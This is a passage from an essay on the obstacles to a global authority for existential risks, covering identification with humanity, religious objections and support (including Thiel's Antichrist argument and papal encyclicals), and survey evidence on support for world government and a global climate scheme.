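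In 1947, the American Anthropological Association had a similar worry about the UN's planned declaration of human rights. If the drafters were projecting, they may have sincerely believed they were describing what all people want. Bilewicz and Bilewicz (2012), in *Who defines humanity?*, see projection as an obstacle to any attempt to improve relations between a majority and a minority by stressing what all humans have in common.

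A global body could run into this problem whenever it had to decide what a reasonable person would accept. If it had to decide how much surveillance people should tolerate to prevent an engineered pandemic, for example, Americans and Chinese might each regard their own answer as the normal human one and the other's as a deviation. Projection could also make privileges harder to remove, because a great power that considers itself the best representative of humanity will think it deserves its veto.

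The best remedy in these experiments was to describe the wider group as diverse. Researchers asked 88 people in Germany to explain either the unity of Europe or its diversity. Those who explained its diversity were less inclined to see Germans as more typical Europeans than Poles. If a group needs many kinds of member, no single kind can represent it. A later review, Wenzel, Waldzus and Steffens's *Ingroup Projection as a Challenge of Diversity*, notes that the groups may then disagree about the diversity itself. These effects come from short exercises with friendly neighbours, and nobody knows how long they last or whether they work between enemies.

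### How many people identify with humanity

The American psychologist Sam McFarland and colleagues published the standard measure, the Identification With All Humanity scale, in 2012. It has nine questions, such as how close people feel to a group and how often they call it "we". People answer each one from 1 to 5 for their community, their country and people all over the world. A person who is warm towards everyone will score highly on all three, so researchers often remove the part of the world score that the other two predict. *The role of early intergroup experiences for identification with all humanity* describes this method.

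Many people say they identify with the world when a survey lets them claim several identities, but far fewer do when they have to choose. The figures below come from IHSN's *World Values Survey 2010-2014, Wave 6* (2021), Pew Research Center's *Attitudes on an Interconnected World* (2023), a poll by GlobeScan, and VoxDash's *Geographical group belongs first*, which shows World Values Survey answers from the 1990s.

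| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, 2010–14 | Do you see yourself as a world citizen? | 75 per cent agreed, including 32 per cent strongly |
| Pew, 24 countries | Do you feel close to these people? | Own country 83 per cent, local community 78, all over the world 50 (medians) |
| GlobeScan, 19 countries | Which identity matters most to you? | Country 52 per cent, world 17, local community 11 |
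| World Values Survey, 1990s | Which place do you belong to first? | Town or locality 40 per cent, nation 34, world 9 |

People can call themselves world citizens without giving anything up or wanting a world government. Whether they put their national or global identity first is a better guide to what would happen if a global body and a national government gave conflicting orders.

Identification with humanity also varies with political views. *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle* reports results from 14,178 visitors to a research website who completed McFarland's scale. Liberals identified more with humanity, and conservatives more with their country. Three-quarters of these volunteers were liberals, so they do not represent any population, but Pew Research Center found a similar gap between left and right in several countries.

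In the largest recent comparison, *Beyond WEIRD societies*, Hamer, Penczek and colleagues (2026) asked 9,807 people in 45 countries how strongly they identified with all humanity, people all over the world and citizens of the world. India, South Africa and Ghana scored highest on all three. Contrary to a common assumption, identification was stronger in poorer, less globalised countries. It was also stronger in countries with more traditional values, which the researchers had expected to weaken it. They suggest, among other explanations, that people who hope to emigrate have a reason to see themselves as belonging everywhere.

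The rankings of individual countries are less reliable. Each participant answered about only one of the three identities, so a country's score for each is based on an average of about 70 people. Indonesia scored among the highest for identifying with all humanity and with people all over the world, but in Pew's survey only 22 per cent of Indonesians felt close to people around the world, the smallest share of any country surveyed. The Netherlands was near the top in Pew's survey but among the lowest for two of Hamer's three identities.

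Even when a country's people identify strongly with humanity, that also does not make their government cooperative. In Hamer's study, the evidence of such identification was most consistent in India, but India's government has refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than half a century.

### Whether it changes what people do

Nancy Buchan and colleagues tested whether people who identify with the world will give up money to benefit it. They recruited about 200 adults in each of six countries, the United States, Italy, Russia, Argentina, South Africa and Iran. *Global social identity predicts cooperation at local, national, and global levels* (Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, 2023) describes a game in which each player divided ten tokens, worth 50 US cents each in local purchasing power, between three accounts.

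| Account | What happens to a token | What the giver gets back | If everyone puts in all ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | The player keeps it | 1 | Each has 10 |
| Local | The researchers double it and split it among 4 local people | 0.5 | Each has 20 |
| World | The researchers triple it and split it among 12 people in three countries | 0.25 | Each has 30 |

The world account therefore posed the same free-riding problem as Barrett's treaty.

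Buchan's team reported in 2009 that people with more international connections gave more to the world account, and that average giving was higher in more globalised countries (summarised in Grimalda, Buchan and Brewer, *Globalization, Social Identity, and Cooperation*, 2015). *Global Social Identity and Global Cooperation* (2011) found that people who identified with the world gave more, even after allowing for how much they expected others to give.

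In the 2023 analysis, people who identified most strongly with the world gave it 1.77 more tokens than those who identified least, with a margin of error of about 0.8 either way. Attachment to the nation or the local community made no significant difference to giving to the world. People who identified strongly with the world also gave more to their own country and locality, which counts against the idea that people who love humanity neglect their neighbours. The link between identifying with the world and giving to it was strongest in Iran and absent in Russia.

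Local loyalty need not be an obstacle either. In *Local Reasons to Give Globally*, Buchan, Jeong and Ward (2017) ran a similar game in South Korea and the United States and found that strong identification with a local group can extend to the world.

These experiments used real money and ordinary adults but did not assign identities at random, so generous people may simply describe themselves as attached to the world. The title of a December 2025 paper, *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, implies that cooperation may also create identity. The paper warns that such games have low stakes and small groups. Unlike a player in a group of twelve, one person among billions cannot see that their contribution matters.

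A more serious limitation for security matters is that the players did not know which other countries were in their group, whereas governments deciding whether to disarm know who their rivals are. Buchan's team withheld this information so that stereotypes would not affect the results. Americans and Iranians could therefore be generous to "the world" without knowing whether their money was going to each other.

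### Whether "we" needs a "they"

Some philosophers hold that humanity could never have a shared political identity because it has no outsiders. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, argued that politics depends on telling friends from enemies, and that humanity has no enemy on this planet. He thought a state claiming to fight for humanity was only trying to deny its opponent the use of the word.

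Two more general arguments lead to the same conclusion. G. W. F. Hegel argued that I can see myself as a self only if another self, whom I also recognise, recognises me. The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor holds that people develop a sense of who they are only in dialogue with others. If groups work in the same way, a group that included everyone would have nobody outside it to recognise it or talk to it.

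Abizadeh (2005), in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, replies that groups need not work in the same way. Both arguments are about individuals, and what is true of each member of a group may not be true of the group. Even if every person needs others, those others can all be fellow humans. Abizadeh also thinks that people confuse internal sovereignty, which is final authority over the people inside a territory, with external sovereignty, which is independence from those outside it. Modern states have both, so authority seems to require foreigners, but a world authority could have internal sovereignty without external sovereignty. He concludes that a global identity is possible in principle, though it may face many obstacles.

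Abizadeh's reply refutes the claim that a global identity makes no sense, but it does not show that many people will feel one strongly. Brewer's theory and the surveys both suggest that the lack of an outside group to contrast with humanity makes this harder. Alexander Wendt, whose theory of recognition predicts a world state, thinks humanity could define itself against its own violent past. Europe has done this to some extent since 1945.

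A non-human outsider, such as AI, might also lead people to identify with humanity. *AI Experience Predicts Identification with Humankind* reports a link between people's experience of AI and their attachment to the human race. In 2020 the psychologist Joshua Conrad Jackson and colleagues found in several experiments that reminding people of robot workers reduced their prejudice against other races and religions. But the most capable AI systems belong to companies in particular countries, and many people will see them as a rival's technology before they see them as alien to everyone.

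### A common danger in place of an enemy

In 1954 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif divided 22 boys at an American summer camp into two groups and set them against each other with competitions. Shared meals and films did not reduce the hostility, which faded only after the staff arranged several problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply. This experiment is the main reason to hope that a shared danger could unite humanity without an enemy.

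The Covid-19 pandemic was a danger shared worldwide, and its effects were mixed. Grimalda, Buchan and others studied donations in the United States and Italy and found that people more exposed to the disease were more generous, particularly to local causes. Grimalda and colleagues also found that people who identified with the world gave more to international relief. Another study, of more than 2,500 people in over 80 countries, found that identification with humanity predicted cooperative health behaviour. But in a survey of nearly 50,000 people in 67 countries, Jay Van Bavel and colleagues found that people with stronger national identities also reported more distancing and hygiene, and more support for public health measures.

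During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments mostly looked after their own people. By April 2020, about 80 countries and territories had restricted exports of medical supplies. Governments could protect their own citizens first, whereas the boys in Sherif's camp experiment could not restore the water for only one group. Politicians also blamed others, and the quarrel between the United States and China over the origin of the virus made cooperation harder.

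An asteroid heading for Earth would be closer to Sherif's blocked water supply. Most existential risks resemble it less because they come from other people. A nuclear war would threaten everyone, but each side would see the other's weapons as the danger. An engineered pandemic or a dangerous AI system would also have a maker, and probably a country of origin.

### Shared identity or fair procedures

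Many international bodies work without much fellow feeling across borders. Governments let IAEA inspectors into their nuclear plants because they gain from the arrangement. The European Union makes binding law by majority vote, although few of its citizens identify more with Europe than with their own country.

Buchan's experiments suggest that identifying with humanity works partly by creating trust. People who identified strongly with the world expected others to give more, and this expectation accounted for about 40 per cent of the link between their identity and their own giving to the world. They also overestimated what the rest of the world would give. Reliable inspections could give the same confidence, with fewer mistakes, to people who don't identify with humanity. The other 60 per cent of the link did not depend on expectations, so inspections might not replace it.

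People's willingness to accept the outcome of a fair procedure may also depend on whether they feel they belong to the group. In a 1996 study of disputes between American employees and supervisors of a different ethnicity, Yuen Huo and colleagues found that employees who identified with the organisation cared most about how fairly the supervisor treated them. Those who identified only with their own ethnic group cared more about whether they got what they wanted. If voters respond the same way, people who feel no tie to the wider group may reject a fair decision simply because they lost.

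How much shared identity a global body needs depends on what it asks of people. A body that counts warheads or chips needs governments to trust its inspectors. A body that can outvote a country on a question where that country has a lot to lose needs the losers to believe that they belong to the same community as the winners, or at least that they will win some later votes. A world state would ask far more, because it might have to send people to fight and die for strangers. National governments have usually asked this of citizens in the name of the nation.

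## Religious objections to a world authority, and religious support for one

Religions have asked people to make sacrifices for strangers, and the largest have followers in almost every country. Some religious leaders have called for a world authority partly for these reasons, while other believers see one as a rival to God. These opponents have three objections, and each needs a different answer.

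| Objection | Text that believers often cite | What might satisfy them |
|---|---|---|
| Final authority belongs to God alone | Qur'an 12:40, which reserves judgement to God | A body that leaves religious law alone |
| Human unity without God is idolatry | The Tower of Babel (Genesis 11) | A body that respects differences between peoples and does not promise salvation |
| Prophecy identifies world government with evil | Daniel 7 and Revelation 13 | Probably nothing |

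The religious objection based on prophecy is the hardest to answer. Believers who accept the prophecy expect the worst ruler in history to arrive with an attractive plan for peace, so better safeguards would only make a proposed world authority look more like the plan they fear.

### Prophecy and the League of Nations

Christian premillennialists believe that Christ will return before a thousand-year reign on earth. The Book of Revelation describes a beast with ten horns and power over every nation, and a second beast that lets nobody buy or sell without a mark. Many premillennialists read this as a prophecy of the Antichrist, a single ruler who will govern the world shortly before Christ returns. In the most influential version, which the preacher John Nelson Darby developed in the 1830s, ten nations will revive the Roman Empire and hand him their power. Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians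 says that destruction will come when people are saying "peace and safety".

Other Christians draw different political conclusions from the same texts. Postmillennialists think Christ will return after the thousand years of peace, so they believe Christians can help bring that age about. Catholics and many Protestants read the thousand years as a symbol.

These readings conflicted over the League of Nations. *In Search of a Global, Godly Order*, a dissertation on the League's religious origins, describes the World Alliance, a Christian peace movement that began on 1 August 1914, as the First World War broke out. Within three months, its members had started societies in five countries, including Germany, Britain and the United States, to promote a league.

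The historian Markku Ruotsila's *The origins of Christian anti-internationalism* (2008) covers American Christians who opposed the League of Nations. Dispensationalists, Darby's followers, thought that the League prefigured the Antichrist's empire. The book also has chapters on Calvinist and Lutheran objections. Lutherans traditionally hold that God rules the world through governments and saves people through the church, so a political body that promised to redeem humanity would be doing the church's work. Ruotsila's Finnish article *Yhdysvaltain kristillinen oikeisto ja YK* traces American evangelicals' later hostility to the United Nations to these arguments.

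The Senate rejected the treaty containing the League's Covenant in 1919 and again in 1920. It is hard to say how much the preachers contributed. The senators' main complaint, that the United States would have to help defend other members' territory, did not depend on theology.

Later writers applied the prophecy to other institutions. In his 1970 bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth*, Hal Lindsey suggested that the European Common Market might become the ten-nation confederacy. The Market reached ten members in 1981 but grew to twelve in 1986. The *Left Behind* novels, which sold tens of millions of copies from 1995, made the Antichrist a secretary-general of the UN. The prophecy can be applied to so many institutions that it is poor evidence about any one of them, but this also lets believers keep it when a prediction fails.

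### Whether end-times belief affects policy

In *End-Times Theology, the Shadow of the Future, and Public Resistance*, Barker and Bearce (2013) asked why Americans supported action on climate change less than existing theories predicted. They argued that people who expect the world to end have less reason to pay for its future. For example, a sea wall might cost 100 today and prevent 300 of damage in fifty years. Someone who sees a 70 per cent chance that the world will end before then would expect a benefit of only 90, and would rather keep the money.

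The two political scientists used a large American survey, the 2007 Cooperative Congressional Election Study. After allowing for demographic and cultural differences, they found that belief in the Second Coming reduced the probability of strongly supporting government action by 12 per cent. Nature World News (2013) reports that the figure rose by almost 20 per cent when they left party, ideology and distrust of the media out of the analysis. Some of the apparent effect of religion therefore overlaps with that of politics.

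The result has other limits. A survey taken at one moment cannot show that the belief caused the opinion, as the title of Religion Dispatches' *Does End Time Belief Really Cause Climate Change Apathy?* suggests. Most churches teach that Christ will return, whether or not they expect a world dictator first, so belief in the Second Coming is only a rough measure of premillennialism. A person who doesn't "strongly" support action may still support it. The question was also about what government should do on climate change, not whether a foreign body should be able to overrule Congress.

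Christian critics also rejected the theory behind the study. Religion & Liberty Online's *Is Belief in the Second Coming of Christ Bad for Creation?* calls it absurd to conclude that someone who expects Christ's return probably doesn't care about future generations. For some believers, though, the two seem to be connected. In *Lifeboat Theology*, Bjork-James (2020) finds from long fieldwork among evangelicals in Colorado Springs that the dominant view of the apocalypse makes the future earth redundant. She also describes a newer, competing theology.

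Many Americans combine religious and scientific explanations of natural disasters. In a 2014 poll that the Political Theology Network cites, 49 per cent said that worsening natural disasters were evidence of the end times and 62 per cent attributed them to climate change, so at least 11 per cent believed both.

### Peter Thiel and the promise of safety

The American investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, has based an argument about existential risk on the prophecy. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, he described the Antichrist as someone who aspires to dominate the world, with Nero and perhaps Napoleon as earlier examples. He told the *New York Times* in 2025 that novels about the Antichrist never properly explain how he takes over. Thiel's explanation was that the Antichrist would talk constantly about Armageddon and offer to prevent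 it.

Thiel and Sam Wolfe develop this idea in *Voyages to the End of the World* (2025), an essay in the religious journal *First Things*. It starts with *New Atlantis* (1626), in which Francis Bacon imagined an island whose scientists had almost complete control of nature. Thiel and Wolfe read one of its characters as the Antichrist, who wins people over with abundance. Nuclear weapons made that offer less appealing because they made science frightening. They quote a 1946 film, *One World or None?*, which presented audiences with a choice between worldwide control of atomic energy and death.

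Thiel and Wolfe's main illustration is the comic *Watchmen* (1986–87), in which a billionaire fakes an alien invasion and kills millions of people in New York, and the terrified Americans and Soviets set up a world government. They conclude that "the way to secure power is to scare us about the future". They also discuss the Japanese comic *One Piece*, in which a world government has ruled for eight centuries and suppresses lost technology. They rephrase the film's question as "Antichrist or Armageddon?" and think a Christian should answer "Neither" and pray for new miracles and new technologies.

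*The Pope and the Antichrist* (2026), also with Wolfe, argues that Pope Benedict XVI believed he was living in the end times and saw signs of the Antichrist in the theologian Hans Küng, whose "world ethos" was meant to bring peace between religions and so between nations. The essay compares Küng to the villain of Vladimir Solovyov's *A Short Story of Antichrist*, who wins followers with a bestselling book on universal peace and prosperity. Thiel's introduction adds that young people fear climate change, AI, nuclear weapons and demographic collapse, and that Benedict could have taught them about the "totalitarian peace and safety" that comes before the end.

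Fortune (2026) summarised this second essay as a warning that the Antichrist will be a technocrat, but the essay never discusses AI regulation. Thiel links the Antichrist to AI regulation in his lectures. According to recordings that the *Washington Post* obtained, he told a San Francisco audience in 2025 that the modern Antichrist would want to stop science, and named the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of the type. In Nashville in October 2026, he presented AI regulation as a step towards a "one world government", according to *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026).

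Part of this argument holds up without prophecy. Frightened people may give a ruler powers they cannot take back, a danger that secular writers on world tyranny also fear. But the threat in *Watchmen* is a hoax, so the story doesn't show what people should do about a real one. In Bostrom's pandemic case, people who answered "neither" would be hoping to avoid both outcomes without a policy for doing so.

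VoegelinView's *Pope Benedict XVI and the End Times* accepts the evidence that Benedict had a lasting interest in the end of the world, but it leaves out his call for a world political authority. He made that call in a 2009 encyclical, a letter that sets out a pope's teaching, so he evidently did not think that his interest in the end of the world ruled out such an authority.

### Replies from theologians, and the charge of self-interest

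Several replies concern the *katechon*, the Greek word in Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians for whatever holds back the Antichrist. Carl Schmitt, the jurist who thought politics needed an enemy, identified it with empires that kept order. Farrow (2026) recounts in *Corrupting the Katechon* that the Austrian theologian Wolfgang Palaver introduced Thiel to Schmitt's ideas decades ago. Palaver wants to remove the concept's sacred status and warns against using it to create empires.

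Other critics appeal to René Girard, the French thinker whose influence Thiel credits for his Christianity. Girard argued that people copy one another's desires, become rivals, and then restore peace by uniting against a scapegoat. He thought the story of Jesus exposes this mechanism because the victim is innocent. Patheos' *Peter Thiel's Political & Theological Vision* (2026) observes that Thiel mainly uses Girard's idea of copied desire. Genealogies of Modernity's *On Not Counting on the Katechon, Part I* objects that Girard's work undermines the religious justification of violence, so it could never support a sacred order that rests on force. This is a strong objection to Thiel as a follower of Girard, though it does not show that a world government would be safe.

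Church figures have criticized Thiel more bluntly. *The Algorithm and the Antichrist* (e-flux, 2026) reports that Father Paolo Benanti, who once advised Pope Francis on AI, compared Thiel's plan to lecture near the Vatican in March 2026 to a "theological regime change". In *The Antichrist?* (Evangelicals Now, 2026), the evangelical theologian Leonardo de Chirico sees Thiel as the would-be thinker of a movement that mixes ideas about the end times with "post-democratic and plutocratic" politics. According to the National Catholic Reporter, critics think Thiel's worldview owes more to Cold War geopolitics than to Christian tradition.

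Thiel also has money at stake. He invests in AI companies, which regulation could restrain, and Palantir sells software to armies and police forces. In *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?*, Smiley (2026) applies Thiel's description of the Antichrist to Thiel himself, citing his extreme wealth, his influence and his technology that helps states watch their citizens. When the *New York Times* interviewer suggested that he might be hastening the Antichrist's arrival, Thiel replied that he obviously didn't think so.

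Thiel's financial motive is a reason to check whether he applies his argument evenly, though it doesn't make the argument false. He seems to apply it unevenly. A company that sells surveillance to governments also promises safety in return for power, but Thiel directs his warning mainly at regulators and campaigners.

### Divine sovereignty in Islam

The Islamic objection is about who may make law. Abul A'la Maududi, who founded the party Jamaat-e-Islami in British India in 1941, held that sovereignty belongs to God alone. In his view, people may apply God's law as his deputies and make rules on matters it does not cover, but no ruler or parliament may change it. The Egyptian writer Sayyid Qutb went further in *Milestones* (1964). He argued that people who accept other humans as their final lawmakers are in effect worshipping them, and on this ground he condemned nearly every existing government,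 including those of Muslim countries.

This doctrine rules out a sovereign national parliament as firmly as a sovereign world one. It also does not support keeping the world divided into states, because Maududi and Qutb both thought that Islam offered an order for all humanity. They would have opposed a secular global body because it was secular.

A government can accept God's sovereignty and still run a modern state. Pakistan's Objectives Resolution of 1949 declares that sovereignty over the universe belongs to God, who has delegated authority to the state through its people. A treaty could likewise describe a global body's authority as limited and held in trust by people. Qutb's followers would reject such a treaty, as they reject Pakistan's constitution.

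Governments have used religious law more often to limit human rights treaties. The Cairo Declaration on Human Rights in Islam, which the Organisation of the Islamic Conference adopted in 1990, made every right in it subject to sharia, or Islamic law. The organisation softened the wording in 2020. When Saudi Arabia joined the UN convention on discrimination against women in 2000, it entered a reservation stating that it had no duty to observe any term that conflicted with Islamic law. Several European governments objected that this left unclear which duties Saudi Arabia had accepted. Governments sometimes withdraw such reservations. Morocco withdrew some in 2011, and Tunisia withdrew most of its reservations in 2014.

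Religious law has been much less of an obstacle to arms control. Saudi Arabia and Iran both joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and when Iran ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, it cited Islamic principles as a reason to consider the weapons inhuman. Egypt has not joined that convention, but its stated reason is Israel's position on nuclear weapons. Governments would have few occasions to invoke sharia against a body that inspected laboratories, because its detailed rules cover matters such as marriage and inheritance, not laboratory equipment such as centrifuges.

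Many Muslim scholars reject the doctrine itself. Hasan al-Hudaybi, who led the Muslim Brotherhood while Qutb was in prison, is usually credited with a book that disputed Maududi's idea of sovereignty and warned Muslims against judging each other's faith. The legal scholar Khaled Abou El Fadl argues that God's law always reaches people through human interpreters, so a ruler who claims to enforce God's sovereignty is enforcing his own interpretation of that law. Abdullahi An-Na'im, a Sudanese-American scholar, thinks sharia loses its religious value once a state enforces it, because people must obey it freely. In the Marrakesh Declaration of 2016, Muslim scholars and leaders from many countries held that the UN Charter was in harmony with the Charter of Medina, the agreement between the Prophet Muhammad and the peoples of that city.

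### Catholic and Bahá'í arguments for a world authority

Pope John XXIII made the classic Catholic case for a world authority in *Pacem in Terris*, an encyclical of April 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. He argued that public authority exists to serve the common good, and that some of that good, including peace, had become worldwide, so no state could secure it alone. States were also equal in law, so none had the right to direct the rest. He concluded that the moral order required a public authority whose power and reach matched the problems.

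John attached two conditions. Nations had to create the authority by consent, because one imposed by powerful states might serve only them. It also had to respect subsidiarity, the principle that a decision belongs at the lowest level able to handle it. Subsidiarity would leave schools to towns and countries, but it can also move decisions up to a world authority when no national government could handle a danger alone, such as a careless laboratory that could endanger everyone.

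Benedict XVI repeated the call in *Caritas in Veritate* (2009), after the financial crisis. He saw an urgent need for "a true world political authority" to manage the global economy, bring about disarmament and protect the environment, among other tasks. It would need the power to make every party comply with its decisions. He also warned that global governance without subsidiarity could become tyrannical.

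The popes were asking governments to give up sovereignty to a world authority, but Vatican City would give up very little itself and has no weapons programme to inspect. The popes also never explained how a body strong enough to discipline a great power would remain subject to everyone's consent.

The Bahá'í faith, which began in nineteenth-century Iran and has several million followers, supports a world authority. Its founder, Bahá'u'lláh, taught that the earth is one country and humanity its citizens. Around 1870 he urged rulers to reduce their weapons and to rise together against any state that attacked another. In the 1930s his great-grandson Shoghi Effendi, who then led the faith, described a future world commonwealth with a legislature, an executive backed by an international force, and a court whose rulings would bind everyone. States would give up the right to make war and would keep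 only the weapons they needed for internal order.

Shoghi Effendi's commonwealth would be a full world state, but he rejected excessive centralisation and wanted it to preserve national differences. Bahá'ís expect governments to make a political peace first, for their own reasons, and spiritual unity to follow much later. They have limited means of hastening that peace because their religion forbids them to take part in party politics.

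### Babel and Jerusalem in *Magnifica Humanitas*

Many conservative Christians read the story of Babel as a case against world government. In the story, people shared one language and began to build a tower to heaven, and God confused their speech and scattered them. On this reading, God wanted separate nations, and reuniting them would be another rebellion.

Pope Leo XIV, in *Magnifica Humanitas*, his May 2026 encyclical on artificial intelligence, finds a different fault in the builders of Babel. They had "a single language, a single technology, a single direction", and their project left out God and eliminated diversity. He thinks such uniformity ends in dispersion because people stop understanding one another. He contrasts Babel with the biblical story of Nehemiah, who rebuilt the walls of Jerusalem by giving each family its own section. Leo stresses that Nehemiah listened to people's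 concerns and did not impose solutions from above.

Leo therefore shares the fear of a forced unity, but he accepts a common project in which the members keep their differences. He uses the term "Babel syndrome" to criticize the modern worship of profit, uniformity, and the belief that a digital language can translate everything about a person into data, but he does not include world government among its symptoms.

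Catholics have usually invoked subsidiarity to protect families and local communities from the state. Leo argues that the highest level in the digital world is now the large technology companies, which control data and set the conditions of everyday life. He therefore uses subsidiarity to argue that states and transnational institutions should make rules for those companies, so that communities have a say. Leo shares Thiel's distrust of concentrated power but already sees it in companies, whereas Thiel expects it to come from regulators.

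Leo is more cautious about international institutions than his predecessors. He asks for more effective ones that protect the global common good "without compromising the legitimate diversity of peoples and nations". He calls the UN essential but in need of profound reform, and blames its weakness partly on its structure and partly on governments that no longer want to support it. He also wants an international framework to curb the race for military AI. But his summaries of *Pacem in Terris* and *Caritas in Veritate* leave out their demand for a world authority, and he does not say in his passages on the UN what new powers it should have.

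Nehemiah's wall is also an awkward model for the most dangerous risks, because a wall protects nobody if one family refuses to build its section. Leo mentions that Nehemiah "addressed any opposition", and Nehemiah also had the Persian king's permission to rebuild. The encyclical does not explain who would deal with a government that refused to do its share. Benedict's proposed authority would at least have had the power to make everyone comply.

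### Doctrine, party and nation

Doctrine alone is a poor predictor of what believers think. The Pew Research Center found in 2022 that Americans in historically Black Protestant churches were about twice as likely as evangelicals to call climate change an extremely or very serious problem, even though more of them believed humanity was living in the end times (76 per cent, compared with 63 per cent of evangelicals). Most Black Protestants are Democrats and most white evangelicals are Republicans, and Pew concluded that party did more than religion to shape Americans' views on the climate.

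Catholics follow the same pattern, even though they share a pope and the previous one, Francis, wrote an encyclical on the environment in 2015. In Pew's survey, about eight in ten Catholic Democrats thought climate change was extremely or very serious, compared with about a quarter of Catholic Republicans.

Despite these figures, religion may still matter, because it may influence which party a person joins. The figures also come from one unusually divided country. Elsewhere, religious faith may go together with identification with humanity, since Hamer's survey found more of it in countries with traditional values.

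National interest usually predicts how governments act towards each other better than religion does. Pakistan and Saudi Arabia both recognise God's sovereignty, but Pakistan built nuclear weapons because India had them, while Saudi Arabia promised not to acquire any. No large Catholic country has made the world authority that popes have called for a central aim of its foreign policy.

A religious belief has the most influence when the people who hold it are concentrated in one party. White evangelicals are a minority of Americans, but they are among the Republican Party's most loyal voters, and a treaty needs two-thirds of the Senate. A senator from a state with many white evangelicals may oppose a global body because of an interpretation of biblical prophecy that most Americans, and perhaps the senator, would not accept.

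## Domestic politics: voters, legislatures and the pandemic agreement

A senator who votes against a treaty may be following most of the public or a determined minority. If most people in most countries oppose a global body, its supporters must persuade billions of people, but if most would accept one, the obstacle is more likely to be governments, legislatures and parties.

### How many people want a world government

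Writers on both sides of the debate over world government have usually assumed that the public opposes it. Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, tested this assumption by surveying about 42,000 people in 17 countries, which together hold 54 per cent of the world's population. They surveyed Britain in 2018, six countries including the United States, China, India and Russia in 2019, and ten more in 2021. Each person read one randomly chosen description of a world government and said how strongly they supported or opposed it.

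One group read about a world government with no further details. A second read about a democratic one, with people worldwide represented through elections or other kinds of participation. A third read about one that had "the right and the power" to deal with global issues such as climate change, world poverty and international peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. A fourth read about a democratic government with those limited powers. The 2021 survey added versions that gave the Covid-19 pandemic as the example of a global issue.

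| Description | Support, counting each country equally | Support, counting countries by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Democratic | 67 | 71 |
| Limited to global issues | 66 | 69 |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69 | 72 |
| Limited to issues like Covid-19 (2021 only) | 64 | 69 |
| Democratic and limited to issues like Covid-19 (2021 only) | 72 | 74 |

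When the 17 countries surveyed are weighted equally, 52 per cent of respondents rejected a world government described without details. The majority in favour when countries are weighted by population is weaker evidence than it looks, because China and India have two-thirds of the 17 countries' people and the figure therefore depends largely on roughly 600 respondents there.

A democratic world government limited to global issues won majority support in every country surveyed except the United States. Support was between 75 and 82 per cent in Egypt, India, Kenya, Indonesia, South Korea, Colombia and Hungary, about 71 per cent in China and 56 per cent in Russia. People in poorer, less free, less powerful and more populous countries tended to support it more. Ghassim and Pauli suggest that citizens of weak countries hope to gain influence and citizens of strong ones fear losing it, though these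 traits overlap and 17 countries are too few to separate their effects well. About 80 per cent of the Indians surveyed supported the proposal, although India has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

In the United States, 70 per cent opposed a world government described without details and 55 per cent opposed the limited democratic version. The second majority is less certain, because only 1,063 Americans took part and almost a third gave no answer. That leaves about 180 for each description and a margin of error of around seven points. Ghassim and Pauli also cite other surveys in which most Americans supported a "supranational organization" that could make binding decisions on global risks. Some Americans may therefore have been objecting to the words "world government".

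### What these answers can show

The respondents had signed up to online survey panels. Ghassim and Pauli matched their samples to each country's population by age, sex, region and education, but in Kenya or Egypt people who answer online surveys probably still differ from people who don't.

The six possible answers ran from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option. Ghassim and Pauli left one out because they thought its meaning would be unclear and hard to distinguish from no answer. In most countries they also left out "don't know", which can encourage people to avoid thinking about the question. The British survey did offer it, and 22 per cent of Britons gave no opinion, compared with at most 1 per cent everywhere else except the United States. Some of the mild answers in other countries therefore probably came from people with no real view. In China, 39 per cent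 "somewhat" supported the limited democratic version and only 6 per cent strongly supported it. Even without the two "somewhat" answers, however, supporters of that version still outnumber opponents across all the countries, by 41 per cent to 17.

A more serious problem is that the question did not mention drawbacks such as taxes, inspectors or the possibility that a respondent's own country might lose a vote. It also left open who would decide which issues were global, and respondents did not hear from anyone who opposed the idea. The survey is good evidence that most people don't reject a world government on principle and that they prefer one with limits, but it is poor evidence of how they would vote after a campaign.

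### When people know the price

Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch (2025), in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies*, dealt with part of this problem by telling people what a policy would cost them. They described a "Global Climate Scheme" to 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and Britain. The scheme would cap the world's carbon emissions, make companies buy permits at auction, and share the money equally among all the world's adults. The average person in a rich country would lose money, because higher prices would cost them more than they received. The researchers gave the amounts for each country and offered prizes for correct answers to questions about who would gain and lose.

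The scheme had the support of 54 per cent of Americans and 76 per cent of Europeans. Fabre and colleagues also asked about it in other ways to test whether that support was sincere.

| Test | United States | Four European countries |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 54 per cent in favour | 76 per cent |
| Question that hides each person's answer | 52 | 72 |
| Willing to sign a petition | No significant change | 69 |
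| Prefer a political programme with the scheme to one without | 58 (Republicans not asked) | 60 |

For the hidden question, people saw a list of policies and said only how many they supported. Only some lists included the scheme. Including it raised Americans' average count by 0.52, which implies that 52 per cent of them supported it, without anyone having to reveal their view of it. For the petition, the researchers said they would send the result to the office of the country's president or prime minister. In the last test, the two rival programmes also contained randomly chosen policies on issues such as taxes and public services.

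Opposing arguments reduced support more. Support was 11 percentage points lower among Americans who considered three arguments for the scheme and six against before giving their opinion. Simply asking people to think of pros and cons themselves lowered it by 7 points. About half of Americans still supported the scheme, but a real campaign would last for months and party leaders would take sides. The parties' voters were already far apart, with 74 per cent of Biden voters supporting the scheme compared with 26 per cent of Trump voters.

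Fabre is also treasurer of a group that campaigns for global redistribution, which he declares in the paper. The team registered its hypotheses in advance and published its data, so others can check the results. It is less clear how far the results apply to a global body for other risks, because the scheme would pay every adult in the world, whereas an authority that inspected laboratories or closed data centres would offer no such visible benefit.

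### Why a majority may not count

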